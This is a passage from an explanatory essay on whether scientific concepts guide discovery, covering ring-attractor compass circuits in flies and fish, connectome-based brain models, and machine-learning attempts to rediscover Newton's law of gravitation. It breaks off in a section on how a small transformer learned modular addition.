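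Hot or cold water in a rat's ear stimulates the balance organs. The model also predicted that if someone tried this in the dark, a head-direction cell would fire in regular bursts as the bump went round and round.

Kechen Zhang proposed a rival mechanism in 1996. In his version, which has no rotation cells, turning the head makes the connections within a single ring lopsided, and the bump slides towards the stronger side. Critics objected that the connections would have to change strength instantly. The two theories also make different predictions. Skaggs's circuit must contain cells that respond to both the direction of the head and the direction of the turn, while in Zhang's original model the cells in the ring respond only to the direction of the head.

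### A bump in the fly's brain

Researchers could not check these ideas directly in rats, because they could not measure how the rats' head-direction cells connect to each other. The fruit fly has a much smaller brain, and geneticists can make a chosen type of neuron glow when it is active.

For *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman fixed a fly's head under a microscope while the fly walked on a ball floating on air. When the fly turned the ball, the scene on a curved screen turned too. They watched neurons that branch in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. Each neuron occupies one wedge of the doughnut. The researchers divided the doughnut into 16 wedges, represented each wedge's brightness as the length of an arrow pointing outwards, and added the arrows to get a single direction.

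In the 15 flies that saw a single vertical stripe, one bump of activity about 82 degrees wide moved round the doughnut as the fly turned. Nine flies saw a more complicated scene and also had one bump, of about the same width. Two identical stripes also produced only one bump, which suggests that it was not just an image of what the fly saw. The wedge that lit up for a given view differed from fly to fly, which a fixed map of the visual field could not explain.

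Seelig and Jayaraman then tested flies in complete darkness. The bump still followed their turns, but errors built up over time. When a fly stood still, the bump sometimes kept its position for more than 30 seconds, about a hundred times longer than the fading of the glow could explain. Even when the glow had become faint, the bump reappeared in the expected wedges as soon as the fly moved again.

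This tuning is unlikely to be a coincidence like the brightness tuning of the chip's transistors, because during the tests in the dark there was nothing on the screen for the bump to follow. But the recordings could not show whether these neurons maintained the bump or just copied it from elsewhere.

### Moving the bump with light

To find out, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used flies, tethered in flight, whose compass neurons glowed when active and fired when a laser hit them. The laser created a new bump at a chosen place on the ring, and the original bump faded away. After the researchers turned the laser off, the new bump settled at a natural height, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. The neurons were therefore not just displaying the output of some other circuit.

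The slow drift ruled out a simpler circuit, in which the most active cell silences all the others. That circuit would also allow only one bump, but the bump would sometimes vanish and reappear at a random distant place. A bump might also block visual signals to the rest of the ring instead of suppressing the other neurons directly. To test this, Kim and colleagues lit two places at once, keeping one laser spot constant and strengthening the other. Above a certain power, activity at the stronger spot always suppressed activity at the other, as expected if the neurons inhibit each other.

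They also asked which kind of ring it was, because many patterns of connection can hold a bump. In a "global" model, the weights follow a cosine all the way round, as in the eight-cell example. A "local" model has narrow excitation and equal inhibition everywhere else. Making the bump jump halfway round the ring should take a stronger signal than making it jump a quarter of the way under the global model, but the same strength under the local model. The laser power required did not differ significantly between the two distances, and the strength of the signal also matched the local model. The fly's ring is therefore connected differently from the eight-cell ring, although the eight-cell ring does add up turns correctly.

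In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Vivek Jayaraman, who led the work, called it "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor". However, in tethered flight, unlike in walking, the bump hardly followed the fly's turns in the dark. Kim and colleagues suggested that a tethered fly may not get the usual signals from its halteres, small organs that sense rotation.

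The fly's compass seems to combine dynamics and representation, which van Gelder kept apart. Differential equations describe it well, as they do the governor, but the position of the bump also represents a heading, even when the fly is standing still with nothing to look at. Bechtel's case for calling the angle of the governor's arms a representation was weaker, because the arms cannot keep a reading of the engine's speed after the engine stops.

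### The rotation cells and their wiring

The rotation cells that the theory required had still not been found. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* found a second population of neurons that carries turning signals and moves the bump in the dark. It was harder to establish how these neurons connected to the compass neurons. Most models had assumed that two neurons were connected if they overlapped in microscope images. Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018), in *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, tested 70 pairs of cell types for connections by stimulating one type with light and recording from the other.

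*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues, 2021) then presented the first complete wiring diagram of the region, made with electron microscopy and detailed down to single synapses, the contacts between neurons. The diagram contains the arrangement that Skaggs and colleagues had drawn 26 years earlier. The compass neurons excite two sets of rotation cells at matching positions on the ring. One set excites compass neurons further round the ring clockwise, and the other excites those further round anticlockwise.

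Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish*, tested Skaggs's mechanism against Zhang's in two species. They measured how much each cell's activity depended on the speed of a turn and how much on its direction. In recordings from 14 flies, they used only these numbers to assign each recorded spot to the compass ring or to one of the two rotation rings, and compared the results with the anatomy. About 80% of their assignments to each rotation ring were correct, compared with 25% expected by chance. For the compass ring, 70% were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance.

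They then applied the method to recordings from 27 zebrafish. The fish's head-direction cells appear to form a single ring, so the fish had seemed a good candidate for Zhang's mechanism. But some of the cells were more active during left turns and a similar number were more active during right turns, so the fish seem to have three rings mixed together in one place. The theory helped Mei and colleagues find two rings that are hard to see in the anatomy.

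### What the theorists had not foreseen

In the classical models, a turn makes one set of rotation cells more active and the other less active by the same amount. Mei and colleagues found that both sets tend to become more active during a turn, one more than the other. A plot of a cell's activity against turning speed, with left turns on one side and right turns on the other, is therefore V-shaped. The compass still works because the bump's movement depends only on the difference between the two sets. Changes of +3 and +1 have the same effect on the bump as changes of +1 and −1, since both pairs differ by 2.

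The visual connections were also unexpected, because Skaggs and colleagues had assumed that visual cells excite the head-direction cells. In the fly, visual cells inhibit the compass neurons, and a landmark controls the compass where this inhibition has weakened, according to text that Abbott (2021) reproduced in lecture slides. As the model predicted, learning still attaches the landmark to the compass.

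Most theorists also expected that a smooth compass would need many neurons, since the bump in a small ring should get stuck at a few positions. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* shows mathematically that a handful of neurons can be enough if their connections have the right strengths, though such a small network is more sensitive to noise.

Other insects may use a different version of the circuit. *A computational model for angular velocity integration in a locust heading circuit* (Pabst, Gkanias and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the desert locust's compass that has a single representation of the full circle and receives turning signals through chemicals that adjust the strength of connections. The model is closer to Zhang's idea, but so far it is only a model, while the fly's circuit has been tested in several experiments.

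### What a wiring diagram can tell without a theory

Hulse and colleagues knew what kind of connections a compass needs. People have learned less from wiring diagrams when they had no such theory. In 1986, biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers who model the worm's whole brain still fit their models to recordings of its activity, because the diagram does not show how strongly each neuron responds or how quickly.

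A wiring map of the whole adult fly brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, followed in 2024. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* treats this brain as a linear system, in which each neuron adds up its inputs, and finds many small groups of neurons that act together but have little effect on other groups. The paper notes that similar analyses of worm and fly wiring had recovered several well-known circuits, so wiring alone can show where some of the divisions are. But people recognised those circuits from earlier experiments, much as Jonas and Kording needed a list of named signals to recognise the chip's clock.

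In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of the whole fly brain based on its wiring. They assumed that every neuron follows the same simple rule for firing and that the chemical a neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits others. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted some of the neurons that a real fly needs to start feeding. They knew which neurons taste sugar and which move the mouthparts, so they could identify the circuit's inputs and outputs.

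In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used a concept instead of a simulation. He studied six cell types in the visual part of the fly's brain and worked out each one's receptive field, the pattern of light that should excite it, from their wiring. The patterns suggested that the cells detect the orientation of edges. Neuroscientists had discovered such cells in cats long before, so Seung knew what an edge detector would look like.

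The most informative study for the question of concepts is *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), by Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues. They built a network of 45,669 artificial neurons with the wiring of 64 cell types from the fly's visual system. They took the sign of each connection, excitatory or inhibitory, from separate measurements of gene activity. They did not know how fast each neuron responds, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse. By assuming that all cells of a type are alike, they reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers. Without the wiring, they would have had to estimate over a million.

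They also assumed that the circuit's purpose is to detect motion, so they trained the 734 numbers, like the weights of an ordinary neural network, until the model could detect motion in video clips. They trained 50 models and compared the best ten with recordings from 26 earlier studies, none of which they had used in training. Researchers already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to increases or decreases in light, and the models' typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 are the cells that respond to movement in one direction.

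Lappalainen and colleagues then removed the task and the detailed wiring, one at a time. With the full wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the model still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but did badly on movement. With the task but only a rough outline of which cell types connect, it did badly on both. This resembles the comparison missing from the chip experiment, between investigators who know what the machine does and those who don't. Here, knowing the purpose added little to the predictions about light and dark but was essential for those about movement.

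Even the wiring and purpose together did not always determine how a cell would respond. One T4 cell responds to upward movement in real flies, but in the 50 models it responded variously to upward movement, downward movement, or no particular direction. The average task errors for these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct models performed only slightly better than the others. A single measurement of the real cell would be enough to identify the correct group, and to determine how two of the cell types connected to it respond to light.

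Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many such measurements an investigator needs. They used one simulated network as the "brain" and gave a second network the same wiring, but not the properties of the first network's individual neurons. They adjusted the second network until it matched the activity of a few neurons in the first, then checked its predictions for the others. The predictions were well above chance, including in a network based on the fly's compass. Without the wiring, the method failed. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent ways the activity could vary, rather than on the number of neurons. A compass should therefore need few recordings, since its activity mostly varies in one way, by moving round the ring.

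Newer work supports the same conclusion. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* (2026) notes that a fixed wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity, and that networks based on wiring from the mouse's visual cortex do better than unconstrained ones on decision tasks. Those networks, too, had to learn a task. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) keeps the wiring of a fly larva's brain fixed and assumes a simple rule for how fast each neuron fires. It finds that the number and strength of a neuron's connections govern the broad response, while the exact wiring governs where signals go. An investigator with a partly wrong diagram could therefore get the overall level of activity roughly right, and would have to check something more specific to notice the error.

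### Is the compass a favourable case?

A sceptic could say that the compass was bound to be a success. It is small, and it represents a single angle that an experimenter can measure from outside. Most brain functions have no such obvious variable to compare with neural activity. The same objection applies to the visual study, since motion detection is among the fly's best understood abilities. Neither result shows that theorists could predict, for example, the circuit a fly uses to decide where to lay eggs.

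Anatomists knew the ellipsoid body was shaped like a doughnut long before 2015, but the shape had not led them to a compass. Researchers had linked the surrounding region to steering and to memory for landmarks, patterns and places. *In silico Interrogation of Insect Central Complex Suggests Computational Roles* proposes that the ellipsoid body has a limited number of separate stable states, which produce sequences of actions, and points out that the recorded bump sometimes moves in jumps. Kim and colleagues' ring model also produces jumps when the scene shifts far enough, so the jumps do not favour either theory. The bump's slow drift in the dark is easier to explain with a ring.

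A harder complaint to answer is that people remember only the theories that worked. Evidence from the fly favored rivals over both Zhang's mechanism and the global model, but these were variations on the same idea. Nobody has counted the circuits that theorists proposed in the 1990s and experimenters never found, so one success is weak evidence of how often this approach works. The theory has not been fully confirmed even in the rat, the animal it was meant for. In 2017 the Simons Foundation reported that scientists had no definitive evidence of where a rat's ring attractor might be, and nobody has yet measured the connections between head-direction cells in mammals.

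The complaint matters less for judging what the concept contributed in this case. Seelig and Jayaraman could have discovered the bump without it, by watching the right neurons while a fly turned. Someone who saw the bump circling a doughnut might well have guessed that it was a compass. The theory was more useful afterwards, when it gave experimenters reasons to create a second bump, to distinguish drifting from jumping, and to look for cells that respond to turns and connect one step to the side. A team without the theory might eventually have thought of all this, but nobody has tried working without it, so there is no way to tell how many years it saved.

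## Planetary motion learned from data alone

Nobody can repeat the fly research without the ring theory, but researchers can easily give a computer program a record of the planets' past positions, without the law of gravity, and see whether it finds the law. Several groups have tried something like this since 2018. Planets make a good test because physicists know the answer and astronomers predicted the planets' movements for more than a thousand years before anyone could explain them.

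### Circles on circles

Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars, but every couple of years it stops, goes backwards for some weeks and then resumes its usual direction. Greek astronomers reproduced these loops by having the planet move round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moved round a larger one. Ptolemy built a full system this way in the second century AD, and astronomers were still using his methods in 1504, when Copernicus noted that Mars was about two degrees ahead of the published tables.

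A point moving round a circle whose centre moves round another circle can trace many shapes besides loops, including an ellipse. Suppose the point moves round a circle of radius 1, while the centre of that circle moves round a circle of radius 4 at the same rate in the opposite direction. When the two radii point the same way, the point is 4 + 1 = 5 units from the middle of the larger circle. A quarter of a turn later, they point in opposite directions, and the point is 4 − 1 = 3 units away. Over a full turn, the point traces an ellipse 10 units long and 6 wide.

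That is the right shape for a planet's orbit but the wrong timing, since a planet speeds up as it gets nearer the Sun. Further circles can correct the timing. If a complex number z stands for the point's position at time t, then

z(t) = a₁ exp(ik₁t) + a₂ exp(ik₂t) + a₃ exp(ik₃t) + …

where each a sets the size of a circle and each k sets how fast it turns. Mathematicians call a sum like this a Fourier series, and with enough terms it comes as close as anyone likes to any smooth path that repeats. (Christián Carman and Ramiro Serra have used 1,000 epicycles to draw Homer Simpson.)

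Ptolemy's successors had enough mathematical power. N. R. Hanson, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy*, criticised historians who had blamed the Ptolemaic system's failings on weak methods of calculation. According to *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985), one or two extra epicycles would have made the circular models of the sixteenth century accurate enough to match Tycho Brahe's observations, the best of their time. Historians have found no evidence in medieval astronomers' books for the popular story that they kept adding circles until the system became too complicated to survive.

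The circles gave no reason for the paths. Isaac Newton supplied one in 1687, when he proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, so a planet's own mass cancels out, and its acceleration towards the Sun should fall as 1/r². For a circular orbit that takes a time T, the acceleration is proportional to r/T². The two agree, as the table shows in units of Earth's distance and Earth's year:

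| Planet | r | T | r/T² | 1/r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

Kepler had good values for r and T, and in 1619 he published the same regularity as the rule that T² is proportional to r³. He had no reason to express it in terms of acceleration.

Newton's law also led to discoveries. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers used the law to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position. An astronomer using epicycles could have added circles until they matched the path of Uranus, but the circles would have given her no reason to look for another planet.

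### Putting the Sun in the middle

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network could move from an Earth-centred view to a Sun-centred one, as Copernicus did. One part of their network, SciNet, compresses the observations into a few numbers, and another part has to answer questions using only those numbers.

SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars, as seen from Earth, for a single week and had to predict both for up to 50 weeks afterwards. It could store only two numbers, and from one week to the next it could change them only by adding a fixed amount to each. Iten and colleagues trained it on 3,665 simulated weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime. Its predictions were typically wrong by less than 0.4% of a full circle, or about 1.4 degrees.

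The two stored numbers turned out to be mixtures of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Each number had to change by a fixed amount every week, and the angle of Mars as seen from Earth does not, because Mars sometimes appears to go backwards. Seen from the Sun, Earth advances about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars about 3.7. The sum of these two angles also advances steadily, by about 10.6 degrees a week, and their difference by about 3.2, so such mixtures suited the task as well as the separate angles did.

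Iten and colleagues recognised the mixtures because they plotted the stored numbers against the Sun-centred angles, which they already knew about. An investigator who had never thought of measuring angles from the Sun would have seen only two numbers that rise at a steady rate.

The simulated data also made the task easier, because both planets moved in circles at constant speed. The real Mars speeds up and slows down, so even its angle as seen from the Sun does not change by exactly the same amount at each time step. Iten and colleagues suggest trying gradually more complicated rules for motion like this. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a later system that also found mixtures of the Sun-centred angles, but it used the same set-up and assumption of steady change.

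SciNet separated its variables better when it was given simulated data from a pendulum slowing down. Of the three numbers it could store, it used one for the stiffness of the spring and another for the damping, and left the third almost unused. In that experiment, the training rewarded stored numbers that vary independently of each other, as the stiffness and the damping did in the data.

### Recovering the force law

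Sun-centred angles describe where the planets go, but not the forces that move them. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) tried to recover Newton's law of gravitation from real data. They took NASA's positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals, and used thirty years of data for training and three more for checking.

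The model was a graph network, which treats the bodies as points and the relations between them as lines. For each of the 465 pairs, a small neural network took the separation of the two bodies and produced a vector. The program applied this vector to one body and its opposite to the other. To predict each body's acceleration, it added up the vectors acting on that body and divided the total by a number assigned to the body. Training adjusted the small network and the 31 numbers, except the Sun's, which stayed at 1.

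Anyone who knows mechanics will recognise the arrows as forces and the numbers as masses. Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second law (acceleration is force divided by mass) and third law (the forces between two bodies are equal and opposite) into the system. It still had to learn each body's mass and how the force depends on mass and distance.

A trained network is not a formula, so they then applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short equation that fits a set of numbers. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), which applies the technique to the orbit of Mars, distinguishes several kinds. Some methods only find the coefficients for a fixed list of terms, while others build whole formulas out of symbols and keep improving the better ones. Lemos and colleagues used a program of the second kind, which could add, subtract, multiply and divide. It tested over 100 million formulas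 on 500 examples of the network's arrows, and favoured those that gained the most accuracy for the least extra complexity. The winner was

**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

where the bold **r** is the arrow from one body to the other and r is its length. Dividing an arrow of length r by r³ leaves a strength of 1/r², so this is Newton's law.

The formula predicted orbits more accurately than the network it was derived from. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the small network with the formula and re-estimated the masses, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons and hardly affect the motion of other bodies. A body's own mass cancels out of its own motion, so the records contain very little information about those masses, whatever concepts the investigator has.

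Lemos and colleagues say that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions. They also helped the program in smaller ways, by giving the formula search the precomputed distance between the bodies and by rotating the data at random so that the network would not treat any direction as special. Their result shows that a program given all of Newton's mechanics except the law of gravity can find that law from real observations. It does little to explain how a program might come up with the idea of force.

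### Counting the variables

Data on positions and accelerations already reflect a physicist's choice of what to measure. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead started with plain video of nine moving systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, although an angle and a speed are enough to describe a single pendulum completely.

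The researchers first trained a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two through a bottleneck much wider than necessary. They then estimated how many variables the network's internal states depended on by counting how many states lie within a certain distance of a given one. Doubling that distance doubles the count if the states lie along a line, quadruples it if they cover a surface, and multiplies it by sixteen if they depend on four variables. A second network then compressed the states to the estimated number of variables.

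For a rigid double pendulum, one arm hanging from another, the method gave four variables, the correct number for two angles and two speeds. For an elastic one it gave six, also correct. But Chen and colleagues rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, using the fact from mechanics that positions and speeds come in pairs. A successor, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), rounds to the nearest whole number instead and also requires the variables to change smoothly.

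The variables had no evident meaning. To check whether they encoded the familiar quantities, Chen and colleagues trained another network to work out those quantities from the variables, using known values for 30% of the data. It recovered the single pendulum's angle to within about 6 degrees, and its speed less accurately. So the variables contained much of the right information in an unfamiliar mixture, as SciNet's did. Chen and colleagues left the translation into human physics for later. For a flame, nobody has a list of the correct variables to compare against, so the investigator gets only the number of variables, their unlabelled values and a way to predict the next frame.

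### A transformer trained on orbits

The most discussed of these experiments gave the network almost no help. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and wrote each system as a sequence of positions. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable weights on these sequences. Transformers are the type of network behind large language models, and they predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. On systems it had never seen, the transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

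Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had organised this knowledge around Newton's quantities, such as masses, relative positions and velocities. They reasoned that a student who understands mechanics can learn a related task from a few examples. So they trained the network a little further on small new tasks and examined its answers for the remaining cases. In 100 tasks based on simple combinations of Newton's quantities, it often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for very similar ones.

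They also trained it to predict the force on a planet. With the correct forces for 1% of the positions in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and applied symbolic regression to five samples of its predictions:

| Sample | Formula that fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
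| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them leave out distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues made predictions with a very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and based each answer on the two most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from those predictions all five times.

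Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample, but this may read too much into the table. Each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, and the search could use sines, cosines and exponentials. Given poor predictions, the search might well return a different odd formula each time. It is safer to conclude only that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law.

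Training also may not have required the network to learn about force. The simulations left out the pull of the planets on each other, so every orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's rules were enough for perfect prediction. A planet's mass, which Newton's formula needs, had almost no effect on its path. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed the problem with mass. They supplied two correct forces from each test orbit, which is enough to work out the effect of the masses, and they trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. The resulting force law was still wrong. However, two isolated bodies also move in ellipses, so Kepler's rules were still enough to predict their motion.

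In a smaller test, three language models since replaced by newer ones (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given the path of a planet and the force at 10 of its 450 positions, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their guesses for the force at the other positions were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data, so their trouble was in recognising that it applied.

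### Kepler or Newton, depending on memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the experiment had put the transformer at a disadvantage. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned which bins were neighbours. A network with a distorted map of space can hardly compute distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

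New transformers were trained on ordinary coordinates instead. Small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the networks to correct such errors. They then predicted well, but when given a long record of past positions, they still did not learn Newton's approach.

What changed that was cutting the record to the last two positions. Over a short interval Δt,

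next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends the path. For example, a planet might circle a Sun at (0, 0) at radius 1, with Δt = 0.2 and units in which GM = 1. In one step it moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0). A straight line would then take it to (1.02, 0.20), but it arrives at (0.98, 0.20), a shift of 0.04 toward the Sun. Dividing 0.04 by Δt² gives an acceleration of 1, which is what Newton's law predicts at that distance. To predict the third position, a network given only the first two must account for the last term in some way.

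To see what the networks had learned, Liu and colleagues used probes, small models trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The table gives the R² of the best probes:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given a long record apparently fits an ellipse and continues along it, as Kepler might have done, while one given a short record calculates something very close to the force. The network with the long record also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between these networks by prediction error would therefore have kept the Keplerian one. This supports Benson-Tilsen's worry that investigators who reward prediction may miss the better idea.

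The reply is limited because every orbit had the same central mass, so the network could not learn how mass affects motion. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the test of learning new tasks from a few examples, and they only speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations. They acknowledge that a probe for force helps only someone who already thinks to look for force.

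### What the designers supplied

| Study | Built in | Left to find |
|---|---|---|
| Iten and colleagues | Two stored numbers, each changing by a fixed weekly amount | Which two numbers to store |
| Lemos and colleagues | Separate bodies, forces between pairs, two of Newton's laws of motion, four arithmetic operations, a preference for short formulas | The masses, and how force depends on mass and distance |
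| Chen and colleagues | Pairs of video frames, a bottleneck, variables that come in pairs | How many variables there are, and one usable set |
| Vafa and colleagues | Sequences of positions in bins | Everything about space and motion |
| Liu and colleagues | Continuous space, correction of small errors, dependence on the last two positions only | How acceleration depends on position |

The assumption about two positions is much weaker than the ones Lemos and colleagues made, and it would suit many systems that have nothing to do with gravity. But it amounts to saying that an object's position and speed determine what it does next, a substantial idea that physicists took a long time to reach. The comparison between two positions and a hundred is good evidence that a starting assumption can matter more than extra data. That fits the claim that the right concept is required in practice, but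 it does not make the concept necessary in principle, because people did get from planetary records to Newton's law, with the help of a great deal of other mathematics and physics.

### Predicting neurons without explaining them

Neuroscientists now train transformers on recordings from large populations of neurons, but they disagree about how valuable these models are. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* contrasts them with the equations of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, which describe a neuron's electrical spike with four variables. The equations predict the spike's shape and explain it as the result of sodium rushing into the cell and potassium then flowing out more slowly. A transformer might predict a neuron's firing just as well without helping anyone understand it. Researchers have already had to fit a second network to a transformer trained on brain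 recordings to look for features a person could interpret.

The author's main argument for theory is that a short explanation can be used elsewhere. For example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered edge detectors in the visual cortex, and their idea that the brain builds complicated features from simple ones later inspired the networks used in computer vision. The author offers Vafa's transformer as a warning, writing that it could follow points of light across the sky but could never send a rocket to the Moon.

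The same essay also makes the case for the opposing view. If accurate predictions lead to drugs that reach the brain, or to stimulation patterns that stop seizures, most people may not mind that nobody understands them. The United States spends over $50 billion a year on its two main science agencies and about $200 million on its arts endowment, which suggests that taxpayers don't fund science for the beauty of understanding. Philosophers who equate understanding with practical mastery would go further and say that no understanding was missing.

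Vafa's result supports the critics less than the essay suggests. The transformer was trained only on undisturbed elliptical orbits, and later work by Liu and colleagues shows how much a change in the set-up can matter. The author also says that condensing data into a short theory is a human activity, at least for now, but Lemos and colleagues had already used a program to do part of it.

The critics have a better argument when the goal is control. A device that stimulates the brain to prevent a seizure pushes neurons into states that recordings of undisturbed activity may not contain, much as a rocket leaves the paths that planets follow. A good theory might predict how neurons behave in those states before anyone has recorded them. Without one, researchers could stimulate the neurons in many ways, record the results and train the model on them too. This could be enough for one device and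 one kind of seizure, but a new drug or a different electrode might require new recordings. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that many brain functions have no short description, this approach may still be the only option for those functions.

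## A small neural network that learned modular addition

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits has 109 million weights, far too many for anyone to trace a calculation through by hand. In 2023 Neel Nanda and four colleagues published a detailed account of a transformer nearly five hundred times smaller that had learned a simple kind of arithmetic. They could read every weight, change any part of the network and run it on every possible input. They found a concept that made sense of the weights, and other researchers have been revising their explanation since.

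### Arithmetic on a clock face

If a meeting starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours, it ends at 1. Mathematicians would say that 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. The clock can have any number of hours. On a seven-hour clock, numbered 0 to 6, the sum 3 + 6 is 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network takes three symbols as input, a, b and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Its output is the answer with the highest score. Each number has its own embedding, a list of 128 values that starts out random and changes during training, so at first the network has no information that 5 comes between 4 and 6. An operation called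 attention mixes the embeddings of a and b in proportions that depend on both numbers. A layer of 512 units processes the mixture, and a final set of weights turns the units' activations into scores.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums, repeating them for thousands of rounds, and tested it on the rest. It soon got the training sums right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. For thousands of rounds nothing seemed to change, but after about 10,000 its accuracy on the sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking, and Nanda and colleagues looked inside the network to explain it.

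### Adding by turning

The trained network represents each number as a rotation of a clock hand. On a clock with P hours, a hand with frequency k goes around k times every P hours, so it moves w = 360k/P degrees an hour. The number a becomes the angle wa, which the network stores as the coordinates of the hand's tip, cos(wa) and sin(wa).

Turning by wa and then by wb is the same as turning by w(a + b). Complete turns make no difference, which takes care of the remainder. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the combined angle:

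cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

To score a possible answer c, the network turns the hand back by wc:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

On the seven-hour clock with k = 1, each hour spans 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 has coordinates (0.62, −0.78). The first identity gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, and the second gives (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at 102.9 degrees, which is two o'clock on this dial. The table shows each answer's score when the clock has another hand that moves twice as fast.

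| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one hand, the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. With two, the lead grows to 1.60, because the answers that come second are different for each hand.

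This help is even more necessary on a clock with 113 hours. An answer that is eight hours off still scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but −0.990 at frequency 35. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The choice seems arbitrary, since four more networks with different random starting weights used other sets of three or four frequencies.

### Stripes in the activations

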